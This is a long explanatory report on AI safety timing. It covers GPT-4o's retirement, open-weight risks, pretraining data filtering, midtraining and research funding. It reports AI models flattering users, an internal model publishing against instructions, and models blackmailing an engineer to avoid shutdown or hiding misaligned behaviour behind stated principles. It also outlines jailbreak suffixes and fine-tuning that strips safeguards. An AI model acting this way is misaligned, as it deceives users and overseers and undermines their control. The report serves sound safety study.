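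OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 190 days after its first attempt. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had improved the personality of newer models in response to users' complaints, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that another reason was OpenAI's difficulty containing the model's potential for harm. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that outside programmers could still build products on GPT-4o after it left ChatGPT.

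Two researchers have studied the protest, which took place largely on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Some users had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and built their working routines around them. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the final retirement, so the six-month delay had not made people more willing to give up the model. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping it, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship. Only about 2% of all classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives.

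These figures come from people who had joined a campaign, so they cannot show how common attachment was. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, while 0.1% of ChatGPT's users might be hundreds of thousands of people. The studies do show that a small, determined group can make a company reverse a decision, much as Parson would predict. Replacing models quickly may also do less to prevent dependence than it seems to, because GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days and some users did not regard its successors as replacements.

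Withdrawing GPT-4o also risked harm. One user told the Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and a former family therapist feared that removing it could lead to suicides.

Many protesters believed that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran 14 scripted conversations about emotional problems five times each with GPT-4o and two later models, and had an automated judge score the 2,100 replies. The empathy scores were almost identical. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising crises (averaging 9.20 out of 10 against 8.41) but worse at avoiding harmful advice or advice best left to professionals (9.28 against 9.70). In a scenario about a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for crisis detection early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. These figures call for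 some caution, because the researchers' own company makes the scoring tool and GPT-5-mini is the smallest model of its generation. Still, they suggest that replacing a model can fix one fault and introduce another.

### What if OpenAI had published the weights?

Because OpenAI hosted GPT-4o, it could restore an old version, redirect sensitive conversations and eventually retire the model. If it had published the weights of the sycophantic version, the rollback would have changed only OpenAI's own service, and anyone who preferred the flattery could have kept it. Some people would have had a strong motive to do so. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that users tried to recreate the model before its retirement. Publication would also have spared these users the loss, because no company can take back published weights,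 whether the model is a harmless companion or has a dangerous fault.

Copies can spread before a developer has time to react. In 2026 one of OpenAI's internal models posted a technical result on a public website, despite instructions to share it only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The result was harmless, but model weights posted publicly would be equally hard to take back.

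Fine-tuning can undo the safeguards built into published weights, so a developer has to assess the worst version that other people could make, which testing the model as published will not reveal. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that anyone thinking of publishing a capable model's weights should consider how a malicious person could feasibly modify it. People may also find ways to make the model more capable after release. One possible remedy is to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data.

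Narayanan and Kapoor would ask how much risk the published model adds to what people can already do with other tools. If the best defences lie outside the model, hosting it may add little safety. They found that in 2024 open models added little risk by helping people find software flaws, but substantial risk by helping them make sexual images of people without consent. The finding about software flaws predates models like Astra, which found previously unknown weaknesses in a hardened browser, so it is not good evidence about models that capable. Their method of assessing the added risk separately for each kind of misuse has held up better.

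### How soon does anyone notice?

Fixing a model after release depends on somebody noticing the harm. For hosted models, the developer can review what customers have done. Narayanan and Kapoor think such review is much easier than building good judgement into a model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account and may be able to connect them to a real attack. The threat of losing an account or facing prosecution may also deter some people. But in 2024 they found little reliable evidence of how well this monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little about it. Automatic filters that block requests as they arrive are easier to defeat. The Centre for Future Generations points out that users with little technical skill can get around them with carefully worded prompts.

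Outsiders keep records too. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on GPT-4o, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), attributes the model's retirement to the lawsuits and users' dependence, but OpenAI gave a different reason. An AI wrote the summary from press coverage, so the monitor is more useful for finding cases than for establishing what happened. Courts can establish facts more firmly, but they are slow, and plaintiffs are still filing new claims. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI over a range of alleged offences in October 2026, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

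Harms differ in how quickly people notice them and in what they can do about them afterwards. The entries below are rough judgements, based partly on the cases above.

| Harm | When people notice | Can the developer stop it? | Can anyone undo the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted model refuses harmless questions | Quickly, through complaints | Yes | Mostly |
| An update makes a hosted model flatter its users | Within days, if the change is sudden | Yes, by restoring the old version | Mostly, unless someone has acted on bad advice |
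| Users come to depend on a hosted model emotionally | After months | Yes, but withdrawal also causes distress | Partly |
| Conversations with a hosted model contribute to a suicide | Often after months, through families, reporters or courts | Only for later users | No |
| Criminals use a hosted model to write phishing emails | After the attack, if at all | Partly, by closing accounts | Sometimes |
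| Someone removes the safeguards from an open-weight model | Perhaps never | No | It depends on what they do with it |

Gradual release works well for problems such as excessive refusals and sudden flattery, because users complain quickly and the developer can change the model before much lasting harm occurs. Phishing is difficult to prevent before or after release, and the money may be better spent on email filters.

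Emotional dependence is the hardest case. A short test before release is unlikely to reveal it, because it builds up over months of conversation. By the time it was obvious, OpenAI could not withdraw GPT-4o without hurting the people who relied on it. The company already had researchers studying emotional reliance in April 2025, but its process for deciding whether to launch a model did not yet include their work.

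## Does it matter when in training a safety measure is introduced?

OpenAI traced GPT-4o's flattery to post-training, the stage where most developers also teach their models to behave safely. Teaching safety at this stage is convenient because a developer can redo post-training without rebuilding the model. But safeguards added then can be easily undone, and several research groups have tried building them into pretraining instead.

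### Why late safeguards can be shallow

The best-known account of the problem is *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi and colleagues, 2024). According to *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), Qi and colleagues found that safety training changes at best the first few tokens of an answer. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If post-training has mostly taught a model to open with a refusal, the model will behave much like the pretrained model once someone gets it past that opening. One common attack searches automatically for a string of characters that, added to a harmful request, makes the model begin its answer with "Sure".

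The safeguard can also fail when nobody is attacking it. Maini and colleagues gave a small model standard post-training that included examples of refusal, after which it complied with almost no harmful requests. They then fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a collection of harmless school maths problems, and it complied with 38.8% of the harmful requests. Companies routinely fine-tune models on their own harmless data, so this could easily happen by accident.

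One explanation, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), is that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities and leaves them intact. What a model learns in pretraining seems to last longer. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning but has much less effect on behaviour learned in pretraining.

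Some newer post-training methods may have deeper effects. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained models on realistic scenarios that call for beneficial traits. They report improvements across dozens of benchmarks, including in fields the training had not covered, and the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure. Shallowness may therefore be a weakness of particular methods rather than of all late training.

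### Four ways to change the pretraining text

Maini and colleagues first had a language model score a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), then used those scores to develop automatic classifiers for the rest. They ran two classifiers on each page and kept the higher score, because they would rather flag safe pages than miss harmful ones. The simplest safety measure is to keep only the pages that score 0.

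Removing pages also loses facts, so the second measure is to rewrite them. Another language model rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3, keeping the information but explaining why the subject was sensitive, in formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures. One original page showed a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, with little more than a caption and an invitation to comment. In the rewrite, a parent explains to a child what happened and how racism led to it. The rewritten collection contains about 100 billion tokens.

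For the third measure, the researchers turned the worst pages, those scoring 4 or 5, into conversations in which one person asks for something harmful and the other politely declines, gives a reason and sometimes suggests an alternative. They also rewrote these conversations as "moral education" articles so that the reasoning would appear outside dialogue too.

The last measure is tagging. The researchers inserted a special marker at random points in harmful passages, amounting to 5% of the passage's length, and never put it in safe text. Training on this text teaches the model to predict the marker when a passage is turning harmful. A program called SafeBeam uses these predictions while the model generates text. It keeps several possible continuations going at once, checks after each token how likely the marker is to come next in each, and discards the half where the marker is most likely.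 From the rest, it keeps the continuations that the model gives the highest probability.

Maini and colleagues tested these measures on models with 1.7 billion parameters. The attack success rate below is the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer after the models were fine-tuned on school maths.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
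| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education added as well | 20.0% |
| With tags as well, using SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Removing harmful text alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think that a model that never sees harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Safety improved because of what they replaced the harmful text with.

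The most direct test of timing involves the tags. When the researchers introduced the tag only in fine-tuning, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time after the maths training, nearly four times the rate for the model that had learned the tag in pretraining. Yet all the models had looked almost equally safe straight after their safety training, so a developer that tested them only then would have seen little reason to prefer the expensive early measure.

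The last row of the table does depend on who runs the model. A company that hosts the model can use SafeBeam for every customer, but someone who downloads the weights can generate text without SafeBeam and ignore the marker.

*Beyond Safe Data* (ICML 2026) goes further than tagging by inserting short reflections at regular intervals on the safety of the preceding text, on the grounds that a model can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into something unsafe. In 1.7-billion-parameter models, this substantially reduced the success of attacks, including fine-tuning attacks.

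### When should the measures start?

Maini and colleagues applied their measures from the first token. Several of the same researchers then asked whether that was the best time. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained four 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each, starting the measures after 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of the tokens. Each model saw only safe text until the measures began, so the 100% model saw only safe text throughout and never received the measures. They also repeated the comparison with rewriting and refusals but no tags.

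They tested each model at three stages. They gave the base model, which had only been pretrained, the beginnings of harmful texts to complete. They tested the instruction-tuned model, which had also been trained to follow requests and refuse some of them, on four standard sets of harmful requests. The third version was further fine-tuned on GSM8K, a harmless dataset. At each stage they generated text both with SafeBeam and by ordinary sampling, which picks at random from the model's ten most likely next tokens.

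| Stage | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% (100% was the least safe) | 0% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After harmless fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |

Sam and colleagues plot the attack success rates but give no table of them, so the ranking of the starting times is clearer than the differences between their rates.

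The paper is inconsistent about the bottom row. In the abstract, the researchers recommend starting after 20% to 60% of pretraining under ordinary sampling, and say that the benefit is clearest after harmless fine-tuning. But in the caption to the chart of results after that fine-tuning, they favour an early start, at 0% or 20%, and in the main text they settle on roughly 20%. Only a start at 20% fits all three. The case for waiting until 60% is weak if the model will later be fine-tuned.

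SafeBeam also has an exception. Against attacks using automatically optimised strings of characters, it worked best with safety measures that had started at 20% or 60%. Under ordinary sampling, the starting time made no noticeable difference to the success of these attacks.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a delay may help because very early measures may interfere with learning basic language, leaving the model with crude rules of thumb about safety. SafeBeam, on the other hand, needs the model to strongly associate the marker with harmful text, and a longer run gives the model more practice. The first idea is still a guess, but they have some evidence for the second. A simple classifier that read the activity in the model's last layer separated harmful from safe text more cleanly when the measures had started earlier, especially with tags.

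Starting earlier cost nothing in ability, at least on the seven benchmarks they used. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Start at 0% | Start at 20% | Start at 60% | Start at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 42.9 | 43.5 | 41.8 | 42.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 19.7 | 22.9 | 21.1 | 21.6 |
| GSM8K | 7.4 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 42.6 | 39.8 | 41.6 | 42.8 |
| PIQA | 76.6 | 76.0 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
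| TriviaQA | 12.7 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Winogrande | 58.8 | 58.7 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| Average | 37.2 | 36.7 | 35.6 | 36.1 |

Most of these differences are small. The largest is on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, where the model trained with safety measures from the start scored about twice as high as the model that saw only safe text. The researchers attribute this to the quality of the rewritten pages. Models given the measures earlier were also slightly more willing to help with harmless requests under ordinary sampling, though with SafeBeam they refused a little more often.

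The experiment does not completely separate timing from quantity. Starting at 0% exposes the model to the measures for all 600 billion tokens, while starting at 60% exposes it for only 240 billion. Sam and colleagues reply that more exposure did not consistently produce a safer model, so quantity cannot be the whole explanation. That is fair, but a stronger design would have held the amount of safety data constant and varied only when in training it appeared.

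The best starting time depends on how the developer will generate text from the model, and the developer may not decide that until long after pretraining has begun.

### Can filtering remove dangerous knowledge?

O'Brien and colleagues had the narrower aim of building a model that has little knowledge of biological weapons and cannot easily be trained to have more, even by someone who has the weights. Post-training works poorly for this, since existing methods of making models resistant to tampering typically fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

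Their filter works in two stages. The researchers used a language model to compile a list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents on worrying areas of biology. Any document in the pretraining data that contained at least two of these terms went to a classifier, which assessed whether the content was a concern. More than 90% of documents passed the first check and needed no further review. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. The researchers also tried a stricter version that removed every document the word list flagged, about 8.4% of those in the main pretraining set.

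They then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They measured dangerous knowledge with a public set of questions about related but harmless biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so the researchers removed many of the questions that were easy to guess and added a harder format that did not display the possible answers together. In that format, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their general abilities did not measurably suffer.

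The filtered models also resisted tampering. They withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the material they lacked, more than ten times as much as models with the best post-training defences could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those defences, but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

Ten thousand steps is still not much, since the attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think good training material would be harder to get, because the public dataset they used had cost over $200,000 to make.

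A more basic weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still answer correctly if a user pastes in a passage that contains the answer. An agent that can search the web could find such passages by itself. Circuit breaking helped because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject even when the text it is given contains the facts. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and pasted passages.

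### What a model knows and how it behaves

On the face of it, these results conflict. Removing harmful text made Maini's model less safe and O'Brien's model safer.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in what the developer is trying to prevent. Specialised scientific knowledge is precise and comes from few documents, so a model that never sees them has little to learn it from. Rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests requires no special knowledge, so a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. A model may also need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and refuse it. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of Maini's filtered models and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones.

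The two studies also removed very different amounts of text. Sam and colleagues describe their 100% model as equivalent to the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, but O'Brien and colleagues removed one area of biology and left in most other unpleasant material. Their result therefore doesn't support training a model only on safe text. The poor performance of Sam's 100% model is also not a reason to keep weapons research in the training data.

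The distinction between knowledge and disposition is useful but imperfect, because filtering did help with one disposition. Pretraining data is full of writing about AI, from science fiction to research papers on deceptive models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that learns from such writing comes to behave like the AI it describes. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of this writing and gave them 4,174 dilemmas, each with one acceptable and one misaligned option. In one dilemma, the model designs its successor and must decide whether to make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own.

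A model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned option 45% of the time on questions for which the researchers had written matching training documents. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%. Keeping that discussion and adding invented documents in which AI systems face temptation and behave well, which made up about 1% of the data, reduced it to 9%. The effect carried over to questions without matching documents, where the rates were 40%, 22% and 6%. Adding good examples helped much more than filtering, which fits Maini's findings about rewritten pages and refusals.

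Skills also complicate the distinction. Finding weaknesses in software draws on general programming ability, which a developer wants its model to have, so it is hard to see which documents a filter could remove to keep the model from learning to do it. Filtering probably suits biology much better than cybersecurity, the field in which Astra reached OpenAI's highest danger rating.

### How late can a developer leave it?

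Tice and colleagues also varied the timing, and their results favour a later start than Sam's do. They trained some models on the well-behaved examples throughout pretraining and others on about a tenth as many, in 1 billion extra tokens at the end. After identical post-training, the first group chose the misaligned option 13.2% of the time and the second 15.2%. Average capability scores fell from 49% to 45% in the first group and 47% in the second. For most purposes, adding the examples at the end looks like the better choice.

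Training between pretraining and post-training is called midtraining. The model still learns by predicting documents, but the developer chooses them more carefully. Midtraining could shape the model with much of the depth of pretraining at a cost closer to that of post-training, which is why frontier developers are interested in it. However, Tice and colleagues used simple post-training without reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the effect would survive the much heavier post-training of a frontier model.

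Developers have reported mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) examines the hypothesis that models come to behave like the AI systems they have read about. According to the summary in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), the effects tended to disappear when the models learned to reason, and more realistic tests showed no clear improvement.

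Anthropic's researchers are more positive. While training its Claude 4 models, the company found that they sometimes behaved very badly in invented dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character it wants the model to have. According to Baines and colleagues, this improved behaviour in situations unlike those in the training data, and the improvement could persist through reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) midtrained two models, each on documents about a different set of principles, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values, which suggests that midtraining can affect what a model learns from the same later examples.

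Baines and colleagues tested how much it takes to overturn that lesson. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by hiring the cheapest crew. They midtrained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who obey the charter. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew, so the model could not tell from the examples alone which motive was right. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

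The researchers then changed 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, to favour the cheapest crew over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time after this. It still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who asked about its principles would not have noticed the change in its behaviour.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a smaller model, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points with ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8 with reinforcement learning in which the model did not reason first. When a model did reason, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still hired the cheapest crew. Midtraining also only partly taught rules that the later examples never demonstrated. The largest model followed those rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without midtraining.

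The tasks were artificial, most conditions had only one training run, and Baines and colleagues expect that frontier developers have better methods than the public ones. But a 2% error rate is plausible in real post-training, and the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI used for GPT-4o also rewarded behavior nobody had intended. Developers therefore still need to be careful later in training, even if they introduced a safeguard early.

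### What small models can and cannot show

Small models are useful mainly because researchers have the compute to train them several times, changing only one thing each time. Without such experiments, nobody could tell whether the filter, the rewriting or something else in training made a model safer. The experiments are also enough to refute a general rule, such as that less harmful text always makes a model safer.

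They are a much less reliable guide to quantities. Sam's best model solved 7.4% of the school maths problems. On CommonsenseQA, which offers five possible answers, all four models scored close to the 20% expected from guessing. A model this weak cannot plan a deception or carry out a long task with software tools, and a frontier developer most needs to know whether early measures prevent such behaviour. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models lacked the abilities needed for realistic tests, so they used dilemmas with two options.

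A model's size can also change the result. Baines and colleagues found that midtraining had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model at any dose, though larger models responded, so testing only the small model would have made the method look ineffective. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining's influence grows with model size and the amount of data, in which case small experiments may understate the value of starting early. Frontier models also undergo far more reinforcement learning, which may cause small experiments to overstate it instead. Good results from starting safety measures after 20% of pretraining in a 1.7-billion-parameter model are therefore not enough reason for a frontier developer to start at exactly that point.

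Published evidence from frontier models would do more to settle the question. Some developers have mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had given precise details about what they removed, how much they removed, or whether the filter worked. OpenAI gave no more detail about the data for Astra.

### What does a wrong choice cost?

Academic researchers can afford to start again. Each of Sam's pretraining runs used 32 GPUs for six or seven days, or about 5,000 GPU-hours, and each of Tice's took about 20,000 GPU-hours. At an illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour, one run would cost roughly $15,000 for Sam and $60,000 for Tice.

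A frontier run like Astra's, with 100,000 GPUs, uses 2.4 million GPU-hours a day, 120 times as much as one of Tice's complete runs. At the same illustrative price, each day costs $7.2 million. A developer that repeats the run must also repeat post-training and evaluation, while its competitors continue their own work.

A developer can fix some mistakes without restarting training. If it gave its model too few examples of good behaviour, it could add more in a short phase late in training, as Tice and colleagues did. Their extra billion tokens took only about 36 GPU-hours, assuming that compute rises in proportion to the number of tokens. A developer could also go back to a copy of the model saved partway through pretraining. With a copy from the 60% point, for instance, it would have to redo only the last 40%.

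With knowledge, filtering out too much is easier to correct than filtering out too little. A developer that filters out too much can restore some of it by fine-tuning the model or letting it consult documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this could even be an advantage for a hosted model, because the company could give trusted scientists access to a biology database and withhold it from everyone else. A developer that filters out too little must either pretrain again or remove the knowledge after pretraining, which fine-tuning easily reverses. If it has already published the weights, neither option fixes the copies people have.

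When a developer is unsure about a small and clearly dangerous body of knowledge, there is a good case for removing it, but someone must identify the danger first. O'Brien's filter was built from thousands of documents about a threat that biologists had been discussing for years. Nobody could have compiled a similar set for a danger that only became apparent after release.

Anthropic has been studying a way to make this choice easier to reverse. Its *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (July 2026) describes a method of confining dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful uses, to modules within a model that can be switched on or off. If the method works at frontier scale, a company hosting a model could later change what knowledge is available without retraining the model. The method would help much less with an open-weight model, since anyone who downloaded all the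 modules could switch them back on.

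## How early can useful safety research be done?

A developer that wants to filter or rewrite its pretraining data needs a tested method before training begins, so the research has to be done earlier, perhaps years before anyone designs the model that will use it. Researchers who start that early face the Collingridge dilemma, because they know least about a danger when they have the most time to deal with it.

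### Which work benefits from an early start?

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, describes five effects that bear on when people should work on existential risks, which could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

One reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer may find that AI was not the greatest danger, that another part of the AI problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. If they had started later, they would have known better what to work on.

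The other four favour starting early. Course setting means finding out whether a whole effort is heading the wrong way, and the sooner people change direction, the more good it does. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in skill, influence or organisation, such as a degree taken at the start of a career. Growth means using labour now to get more of it later, by investing money or by recruiting people who recruit others. Ord thinks an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Serial depth matters when each stage of a project must be finished before the next can begin, as with the storeys of a skyscraper, so extra people can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this one because examples from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

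Ord concluded that people should begin with course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He guessed that research done too early might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction might have ten times as much. If both guesses are right, an hour spent well could be worth a hundred times as much as an hour spent badly. Ord did allow for some early technical research, mainly for its side effects, since it can show whether a risk is credible and give a new field enough academic standing to attract other researchers.

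Nearsightedness was a serious problem in 2014 because large language models did not exist, so nobody could have tested when to start filtering a model's training data. But Ord also relied on a survey in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI around 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. The advice to recruit people and raise money first depends on having those decades, because recruits may still be in training if the danger comes sooner.

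### What if nobody knows when the danger will come?

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, added this uncertainty to Ord's account. Only people working now can do anything about a danger that arrives in five years, so each of them contributes a larger share of the total work on it than on a danger that arrives in fifty, which many more people will have a chance to work on.

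The report compares a scenario in which roughly human-level AI arrives "soon", within 20 years, with one in which it arrives "later", in 20 to 70 years. The value of an extra unit of work in each scenario is the probability of that scenario multiplied by the chance that the extra unit solves the problem.

To estimate that chance, Cotton-Barratt assumes that nobody knows even roughly how hard the problem is. It might take a hundred researcher-years or a hundred thousand. Under that much uncertainty, each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of success, so going from 100 units to 200 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The value of one more unit is then proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work people will have done by the time they need the answer. The comparison becomes:

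value(soon) / value(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon)

Here p is the probability of each scenario, and n is how relevant today's work would prove to be, which accounts for nearsightedness.

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the institute to estimate each ratio. By their median estimates, the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, but work on it would be 1.5 times as relevant, and the later problem would eventually receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one.

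A second version of the model assumes that work attracts more work, so that anyone who raises the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher permanently. With the median estimates, work on the later problem is then about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt built the two versions to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The estimates varied so much that multiplying the lowest figure for each ratio in the first version gives 0.12, while multiplying the highest gives 153.

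As a simpler example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that a danger arrives early, after people have done 100 units of work on it, and an 80% chance that it arrives late, after 1,000 units. The last two rows add Ord's guesses about nearsightedness and growth.

| Use of one unit of work today | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Research for the early danger | 0.2 ÷ 100 | 0.002 |
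| Research for the late danger | 0.8 ÷ 1,000 | 0.0008 |
| Research for the late danger, if only a tenth proves relevant | 0.8 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10 | 0.00008 |
| Recruiting that yields ten units of research for the late danger | 10 × 0.8 ÷ 1,000 | 0.008 |

Research for the early danger is worth two and a half times as much as research for the late one, although the late one is four times as likely. It remains more valuable as long as the early danger has more than about a 9% chance of happening. Recruiting is worth more than either kind of research, but it contributes nothing if the danger comes before the recruits are ready.

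Cotton-Barratt warns in an appendix that the result is sensitive to how quickly returns diminish. If the chance of success rose with the square root of the work done instead of its logarithm, research for the late danger would be worth about a quarter more than research for the early one. Nobody has measured which curve better fits AI safety.

Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people would avoid work on early scenarios out of self-interest. If such a scenario has a 1% chance of happening, people who prepare for it have a 99% chance of seeming to have wasted their time, and few want to risk twenty years of their careers on that.

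### How fast should funders spend?

Money raises the same problem as labour, since a funder can invest it and spend more later. Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a detailed model of this choice for the Center on Long-Term Risk in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people across most kinds of mental work. In their model, a single funder divides money each year between research, influence over AI developers, and savings, which grow. Research slowly goes out of date, and influence becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. The chance that AGI goes well depends on how much research and influence the funder has built up by the time it arrives.

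Cook and Corlouer found that, in most of the cases they tried, funders should spend between 5% and 35% of their capital each year. They estimated that funders actually spend 3% at most. The recommended rate was highest when AGI was likely by 2030 and hard to make safe. If AGI was likely only around 2050, however, a harder problem called for slower spending. This is because the chance of success in their model stays close to zero until the funder has made a good deal of progress, then climbs steeply. A funder who is far from that point and has decades left does better to save for later.

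The model can include a "fire alarm", a clear sign that AGI is a known number of months away, after which the funder spends quickly. With the inputs Cook and Corlouer chose, including the alarm raised the best rate of spending before it, since a last-minute effort requires a plan and people who can carry it out.

The model's percentages are much less reliable than the direction of its result. It has about 40 inputs, and Cook spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". It also largely leaves out research funded by anyone else, which the two consider its biggest weakness. Another hazard of saving is that the money can disappear. More than half of the $32.3 billion they counted as available belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month.

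*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research group Forethought, includes a factor the earlier models left out, which is how good the future would be if an AI takeover were prevented. The value of work to prevent a takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of that future, and the future's value may also depend on when AI arrives.

The note considers worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It gives two estimates, one from each author, of how well the future would go if people kept control of AI, and both are highest for 2035. A very fast transition seemed more likely to leave power in a few hands, and a late one seemed more likely to give authoritarian governments more influence. On these estimates, safety work in the 2027 world would have to reduce the risk of takeover by 29% or 54% more than work in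 the 2035 world to be equally valuable, depending on the estimate used.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start at once may well meet that threshold. Funders probably can't, because new projects need time to hire and train people before they can use large sums. Forethought admits that it might have ranked the dates differently if it had made the estimates on another day.

The median results in these comparisons differ by at most a factor of about three, which is less than the likely difference between a good project and a mediocre one. For an individual researcher, having a good idea and the skills to pursue it probably matters more than choosing the right scenario.

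### Must research wait for the models it concerns?

The calculations above assume that people can do safety research at any time, but some of it may be impossible until the relevant systems exist. In 2023, Anthropic said that a major reason it builds frontier models is that safety researchers need to work on them. Sam Altman wrote in the same year that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Critics reply that this belief is convenient for companies that profit from building such models.

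A 2026 study tested the claim on 521 papers and blog posts about AI safety, published between 2019 and 2025 and listed in three annual reviews of the field. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how much each one's central result depended on access to frontier models. Work that used a frontier model got the highest score only if it contained evidence that a weaker model would not have been enough. GPT-5.6 Sol could score 477 of the 521.

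| How far the central result depended on frontier models | All scored work | Most cited quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, or weaker models were enough | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Stronger models helped, but weaker ones also showed the result | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| Frontier models were necessary | 2.7% | 7.3% |

The top category contains only 13 contributions, seven of them among the most cited. One is an OpenAI paper on teaching its reasoning model o1 to think through written safety rules before answering. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study, is more typical. It found that models facing replacement in an invented company sometimes resorted to blackmail. The study tested several leading models, but DeepSeek-R1, which the classifier did not count as frontier, blackmailed in 79% of trials of the main scenario. The researchers could therefore have discovered the behaviour without the leading models, though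 those models' results made it more relevant to customers.

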